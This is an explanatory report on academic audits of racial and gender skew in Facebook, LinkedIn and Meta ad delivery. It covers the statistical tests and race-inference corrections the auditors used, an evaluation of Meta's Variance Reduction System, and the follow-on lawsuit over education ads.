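The figure of 976 shows that the skew among people labeled "Black" is almost entirely hidden, because about half of them are not Black. The algorithm shows the ad to too few of the Black people in this group and too many of the others, and the two errors almost exactly cancel out. The remaining measured skew comes from the people labeled white.

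The equations in the researchers' proof lead to a general formula. Let *p* be the share of people labeled Black who are not Black, here about 0.50, and *q* the share of people labeled white who are Black, here about 0.14. Then:

D with inferred race = D with true race × (1 − *p* − *q*) / (1 + (1 − *S*)(*p* − *q*))

In the example, this reduces 6.5 points to 2.2. As long as *p* and *q* add up to less than 1, inference shrinks the skew without reversing it.

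### Correcting for the errors

The auditor does not know *R* or *S* in a real audit. But the platform's report supplies two numbers for the first ad, its viewers labeled Black and its viewers labeled white. With the false discovery rates from a voter file, these give two equations with two unknowns:

976 = *R* × [7,466 × *S* + 7,534 × (2 − *S*)]

1,065 = *R* × [2,156 × *S* + 12,844 × (2 − *S*)]

The first equation splits the 15,000 people labeled Black into 7,466 who are Black and 7,534 who are not. The second splits the people labeled white the same way. The model treats people from other groups as if they were white. Solving the equations gives an *R* of about 0.065 and an *S* of about 0.87. The auditor can then estimate how many people of each race saw the ad and repeat the significance test with the corrected numbers. In the example, this raises Z to 3.73.

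The correction enlarges the measured skew, but also any difference that arose by chance, and the auditor then tests the corrected numbers as if they had been observed directly. Here the correction multiplies Z by about 2.7, so an original Z of roughly 0.6 would pass the 1.64 cutoff. If an auditor corrected both ads, two ads with no skew would pass about a quarter of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that they model only the expected error and leave its variance to future work. For now, the correction is better suited to estimating the size of a skew than to proving that one exists.

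With a larger audience or a stricter threshold, the errors would hide fewer skews. With 10,000 people and a 50% threshold, the errors hid skews with *S* between 0.73 and 0.91 that the auditor would have detected using true race. With 30,000 people, the range narrowed to 0.85 to 0.95, and a 90% threshold narrowed it further, to 0.92 to 0.95. But a larger audience costs more to reach, and a stricter threshold excludes people whose names do not strongly indicate their race.

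The researchers got all these results from simulated ads, so they could set the true skew but could not show that real platforms behave like the model. The model also compares only two groups, so the auditor has to decide which of the two everyone else resembles.

Its most important assumption is that the algorithm's skew follows people's true race. The researchers defend this by noting that Meta's algorithms use detailed data about users' behavior, which is likely to track true race more closely than BISG does. But if an algorithm steered ads by neighborhood, one of BISG's two inputs, it might show a white person in a mostly Black neighborhood the same ads as their Black neighbors, and BISG might label that person Black. BISG's errors would then follow the same pattern as the ad delivery, and the auditor could overestimate the racial skew instead of underestimating it.

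## Testing the difference, and what the audits found

Even if an algorithm treats two ads identically, their audiences will rarely contain exactly the same share of women, because chance affects who sees each ad. The auditors therefore have to decide how large D must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Imana and colleagues use a Z-test for two proportions, which divides D by its standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce:

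Z = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two ads' shares of women, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of impressions, and *s* is the share of women in both ads' impressions combined. In the 2021 job audit, the researchers called a skew statistically significant if Z was above 1.96 or below −1.96. An algorithm with no skew would produce such a value only about 5% of the time.

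### A worked example from LinkedIn

In one LinkedIn audience, 233 of the Domino's ad's 474 usable impressions went to women, or 49.2%. For the Instacart ad the figure was 232 of 426, or 54.5%. D is therefore 5.3 percentage points. Women account for 465 of the 900 impressions combined, or 51.7%, so:

Standard error = √[0.517 × 0.483 × (1/474 + 1/426)] = 0.0334

Z = 0.053 / 0.0334 = 1.59

The gap is in the direction a biased algorithm would produce, with more women seeing the Instacart ad, but its test statistic is below the 1.96 threshold. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time.

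That does not prove that LinkedIn's algorithm had no skew. With samples this small, D has to reach about 6.5 points (1.96 × 3.34) to count as significant, and chance can often push the measured gap below that threshold even when the real gap is larger. The probability that a test detects a real skew of a given size is its statistical power. If the real gap were 5 points, this test would detect it only about a third of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the auditors would need roughly 1,600 usable impressions per ad, more than three times as many as they had.

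The same calculation for all three pairs of jobs in this audience gives:

| Pair | Women, first ad | Women, second ad | D | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instacart / Domino's | 232 of 426 (54.5%) | 233 of 474 (49.2%) | 5.3 points | 1.59 |
| Netflix / Nvidia | 272 of 512 (53.1%) | 258 of 490 (52.7%) | 0.5 points | 0.15 |
| Reeds / Leith | 166 of 358 (46.4%) | 160 of 305 (52.5%) | −6.1 points | −1.56 |

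A positive D means the skew matches the existing workforces. D was negative for the Reeds and Leith ads, because the car dealer's ad reached a larger share of women than the jeweler's.

### Job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn

Imana and colleagues ran all the job ads in February 2021. They tested each pair on three audiences per platform, first with a conversion objective. On Facebook they then repeated the tests with the reach objective. The table gives the number of audiences in which the gender skew was significant.

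| Platform and objective | Delivery drivers | Software engineers | Sales associates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, conversion | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Facebook, reach | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| LinkedIn, conversion | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

With the conversion objective, every gender skew in Facebook's ad delivery was in the same direction as the skew in the existing workforces. More men saw the ads for Domino's, Nvidia and Leith, and more women saw those for Instacart, Netflix and Reeds.

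Facebook could blame skew on the advertiser's request for conversions under the conversion objective, but it could not use that explanation under the reach objective. The gap between the ads narrowed for all three jobs under the reach objective, which suggests that asking for conversions added to the skew. But most of the differences were still statistically significant, and the researchers attribute the remaining skew to the platform.

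LinkedIn's one significant result, for the sales jobs, had a Z of 2.15. With nine tests and no real skew, there is about a 37% chance that at least one will cross the 1.96 threshold, so a single narrow result is weak evidence. The direction of the skew is also unclear. Imana and colleagues write that it was the opposite of what they expected, with "more women for the Reeds ad", but they had predicted more women for Reeds. They may have named the wrong company, since the table above shows a larger share of women in the Leith ad's audience.

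LinkedIn's smaller samples probably don't fully explain why the platforms' results differed. For the sales ads on Facebook, Z was 11 or more. If each ad had between 3,000 and 5,000 impressions, that implies a gap of about 11 to 14 percentage points, which would have been significant even with LinkedIn's few hundred impressions. Wrongly matched names would have shrunk the gap on LinkedIn somewhat. Still, the results make it unlikely that LinkedIn had a skew as large as Facebook's in early 2021, though they don't rule out a skew of several points.

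### People who see an ad more than once

The Z-test assumes that observations are independent, but ad impressions may not be. If one man sees the Domino's ad five times, the test counts him as five men, although the algorithm may have chosen him only once. The sample then looks larger than it is, which makes Z too high. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that only the platform can check whether the observations are independent.

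If everyone saw an ad *k* times, the real sample would be *k* times smaller and the true Z would be lower by a factor of roughly √*k*. With two impressions per person, the LinkedIn driver result would drop from 1.59 to 1.12. The Z of 11 for the Facebook sales ads would fall below 1.96 only if each person accounted for more than 30 impressions. Repeat impressions could therefore have created a borderline result, but they are a poor explanation for Facebook's largest skews.

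For the education audit, Imana and colleagues largely removed this problem by counting unique viewers, which Meta reports as "Reach". The same person could still see both ads in a pair, so the two samples were not fully independent. The researchers targeted a large audience to make such overlap less likely.

They also switched to a one-sided test because they had predicted that the for-profit college's ad would reach the larger share of Black viewers. This lowered the cutoff from 1.96 to 1.64, which makes the predicted skew easier to detect, but the test cannot detect a skew in the other direction.

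Finally, they corrected for running several tests. Six one-sided tests of an algorithm with no skew have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Holm's method reduces this risk by ranking the results by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/6 (0.0083), the next below 0.05/5 (0.01), and so on up to 0.05. The auditor stops at the first result that fails and treats it and all weaker results as not significant. The strongest of the six results needs a Z of about 2.39 to pass. LinkedIn's one significant result in 2021 would have failed a similar standard for nine two-sided tests.

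### College ads on Meta

The education ads ran between April 2023 and April 2024. Each reached at least 1,500 people, so a gap of about 3 points was statistically significant. The researchers ran three pairs of neutral ads, each on an original and a flipped audience.

In all six comparisons, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black viewers than the public college's ad. Five of the six results were significant, and Holm's correction did not change the conclusions. The exception was the pairing of American InterContinental with Fort Hays State on the flipped audience. Imana and colleagues suggest that this pair's weaker contrast in enrollment may be the reason. The Strayer and Monroe results were significant on both the original and flipped audiences, so location is unlikely to explain them.

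Colleges seldom advertise with a plain picture of a campus, so the researchers repeated the experiment with images from the colleges' own ads. They looked through each college's current ads on Meta and recorded the apparent race of the people in them. Black faces were more common in the for-profit colleges' ads and white faces in the public colleges' ads. The researchers then chose one typical ad for each college.

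These realistic ads increased the skew. For Strayer and Colorado State, D was 7 points in one neutral comparison and 11 points in a realistic one. All three pairs now had a significant skew, including the pair that had been the exception. The test cannot fully separate the colleges' responsibility from Meta's, because the colleges chose the faces and Meta's algorithm determined who saw them. Still, a college that wants a racially mixed set of applicants could unknowingly reach a less mixed audience than it targeted.

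The researchers also tested ads for the three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny. Each ad reached a larger share of Black viewers than the ad for the public college it was paired with, and the difference was significant for two of the three pairs. In one pair, 52% of the DeVry ad's viewers were Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's.

This part of the audit is less conclusive than the neutral experiments. The ads were again realistic, so their pictures may have caused some of the skew. In addition, DeVry admitted 44% of its applicants and Colorado State 98%, a far bigger gap than the one between Strayer and Colorado State. An algorithm that considered educational qualifications might treat the two ads differently because of that gap.

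The education ads used the "traffic" objective, which advertisers choose when they want visits to their website, so Meta could again attribute the skew to the advertiser's request. Imana and colleagues did not repeat the college ads with the reach objective, so the audit does not show how much of the skew would have remained.

### Meta's remedy for housing ads

By the time the education ads ran, Meta had begun changing how it delivered some other kinds of ads. The Justice Department had accused it of discriminatory housing advertising, and in a 2022 settlement Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Meta introduced VRS for housing ads in 2023 and then voluntarily extended it to employment and credit ads, but not to education ads.

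VRS compares an ad's impressions with a baseline. Imana and colleagues explain that the baseline comes from everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days, with people who saw more ads counting for more. If men and women are equally numerous in that group but men received 60% of those earlier impressions, the baseline is 60% men.

The settlement measures an ad's "variance" from this baseline by adding up the differences for each group and dividing by two. If the baseline is 50% men and 50% women, but an ad's impressions are 40% men and 60% women, each group differs by 10 points, so the variance is 10%. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep the variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of ads when measured by gender and for 81% when measured by estimated race.

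While an ad runs, VRS periodically estimates the variance and adjusts the bids Meta makes for the advertiser. It raises bids where that should reach more of an underserved group, and lowers them where the ad is already reaching too many people from another group. The part of the system that chooses the adjustment uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance estimate, and does not receive the user's race or gender directly.

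Imana and colleagues identified several weaknesses in these terms. Because the settlement counts impressions, Meta could show an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman and report perfect balance. Meta could also meet the 81% target for race while leaving out the largest 19% of ads. The researchers examined a sample of 32,867 political ads because Meta publishes spending and impressions for such ads. The largest 19% accounted for almost 79% of impressions. The researchers did not find that Meta had exploited either loophole.

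The settlement provided for an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, but Meta proposed and paid the firm. Guidehouse recalculated the variance from figures that Meta supplied and ran no test ads of its own.

### Running the same ad twice

To test VRS independently, the researchers adapted the paired-ad design. The earlier audits compared different ads under the same algorithm, but this one ran the same ad with and without VRS. The researchers switched VRS on by declaring an ad to be about housing. Real housing ads must carry this label, so they used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf, colleges, insurance and financial services.

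Each ad had a $20 budget and ran for 24 hours. Six ads, two traits (race and gender) and three repetitions gave 36 pairs. The lists for each audience contained 7,500 people from each combination of race and gender.

The two copies went to separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other. This weakens the original design's control, since rival advertisers may have bid differently for the two audiences. Partly for this reason, the researchers repeated each test on three random audiences. They also had to infer from public statements that the housing label switches VRS on. If Meta treats housing ads differently in some other way, the measured effect of VRS would include that difference.

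Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With VRS, it was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender had less room to improve, because it was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 ads without VRS.

The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads with VRS, which was 42% Black and 45% male. This is somewhat circular, because ads with VRS tend to be close to their own average. But the researchers also estimated how many people from each group Meta had matched to accounts, and got nearly the same proportions, 43% Black and 45% male. That makes it more plausible that VRS was moving the ads toward the right target.

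But ads with VRS reached about 10% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid about 12% more for every 1,000 people reached. The researchers also compared how many people in each group saw the hair-product ad, which Meta showed disproportionately to Black users and women when VRS was off. The ad's audience became more balanced with VRS on, but in four of six comparisons the ad reached fewer people in both groups, including the one VRS was supposed to help.

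VRS also had much less effect outside housing. Black users received 60–65% of the hair-product ad's impressions without VRS, 43–44% when the researchers labeled it as a housing ad, and 55–60% when they labeled it as an employment or credit ad. Under those last two labels, the variance stayed above 10%. This did not breach the settlement's targets, which applied only to housing. But the test used one ad that was not really about a job or a loan, so it cannot establish how much VRS helped actual job and credit ads.

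To find out whether the extra cost was unavoidable, the researchers compared a single $20 campaign using VRS with four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of the 36 comparisons for each group, the split campaigns reached more people at a lower cost per person. Most advertisers could not split their budgets this way because they do not know the race of the people they target. Meta could do it using its own estimates of race, but it would then be assigning people to campaigns based on those estimates, which VRS avoids.

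### After the settlement

The Justice Department said a court would oversee Meta's ad system through June 2026, according to Next TV's *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight*. That date has passed, so unless the court extended its oversight, the settlement no longer obliges Meta to run VRS or meet the targets, although Meta may have chosen to continue. The 2025 evaluation describes how Meta delivered ads under the settlement, and its figures may not hold for ads running in late 2026. The job results predate VRS.

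In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organization in Washington, D.C., sued Meta in the local Superior Court over education advertising, which the settlement had left out. *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges racial discrimination in access to higher education on Facebook and Instagram, accusing Meta of steering ads for for-profit colleges toward Black users and ads for public colleges toward white users. Imana and colleagues had reported the same pattern the year before.

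Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court refused in July 2025 (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*). Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* reports that the court called the allegations "archetypal" discrimination claims. At this stage a judge asks whether the alleged conduct, if it happened, would break the law, so the ruling let the suit proceed without deciding whether Meta had discriminated.

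The center relies on the D.C. Human Rights Act and the district's consumer protection law, according to *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, published by the Washington Lawyers' Committee, whose lawyers represent the center. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against disparate impact concerns Title VII, so it does not settle what these local laws require. Brookings sees the suit as a model for using state civil rights and consumer protection laws while the federal government retreats from enforcing its own. In a lawsuit, a court can also order a company to hand over internal records that the auditors never had, including evidence of how its algorithm chose who saw an ad.
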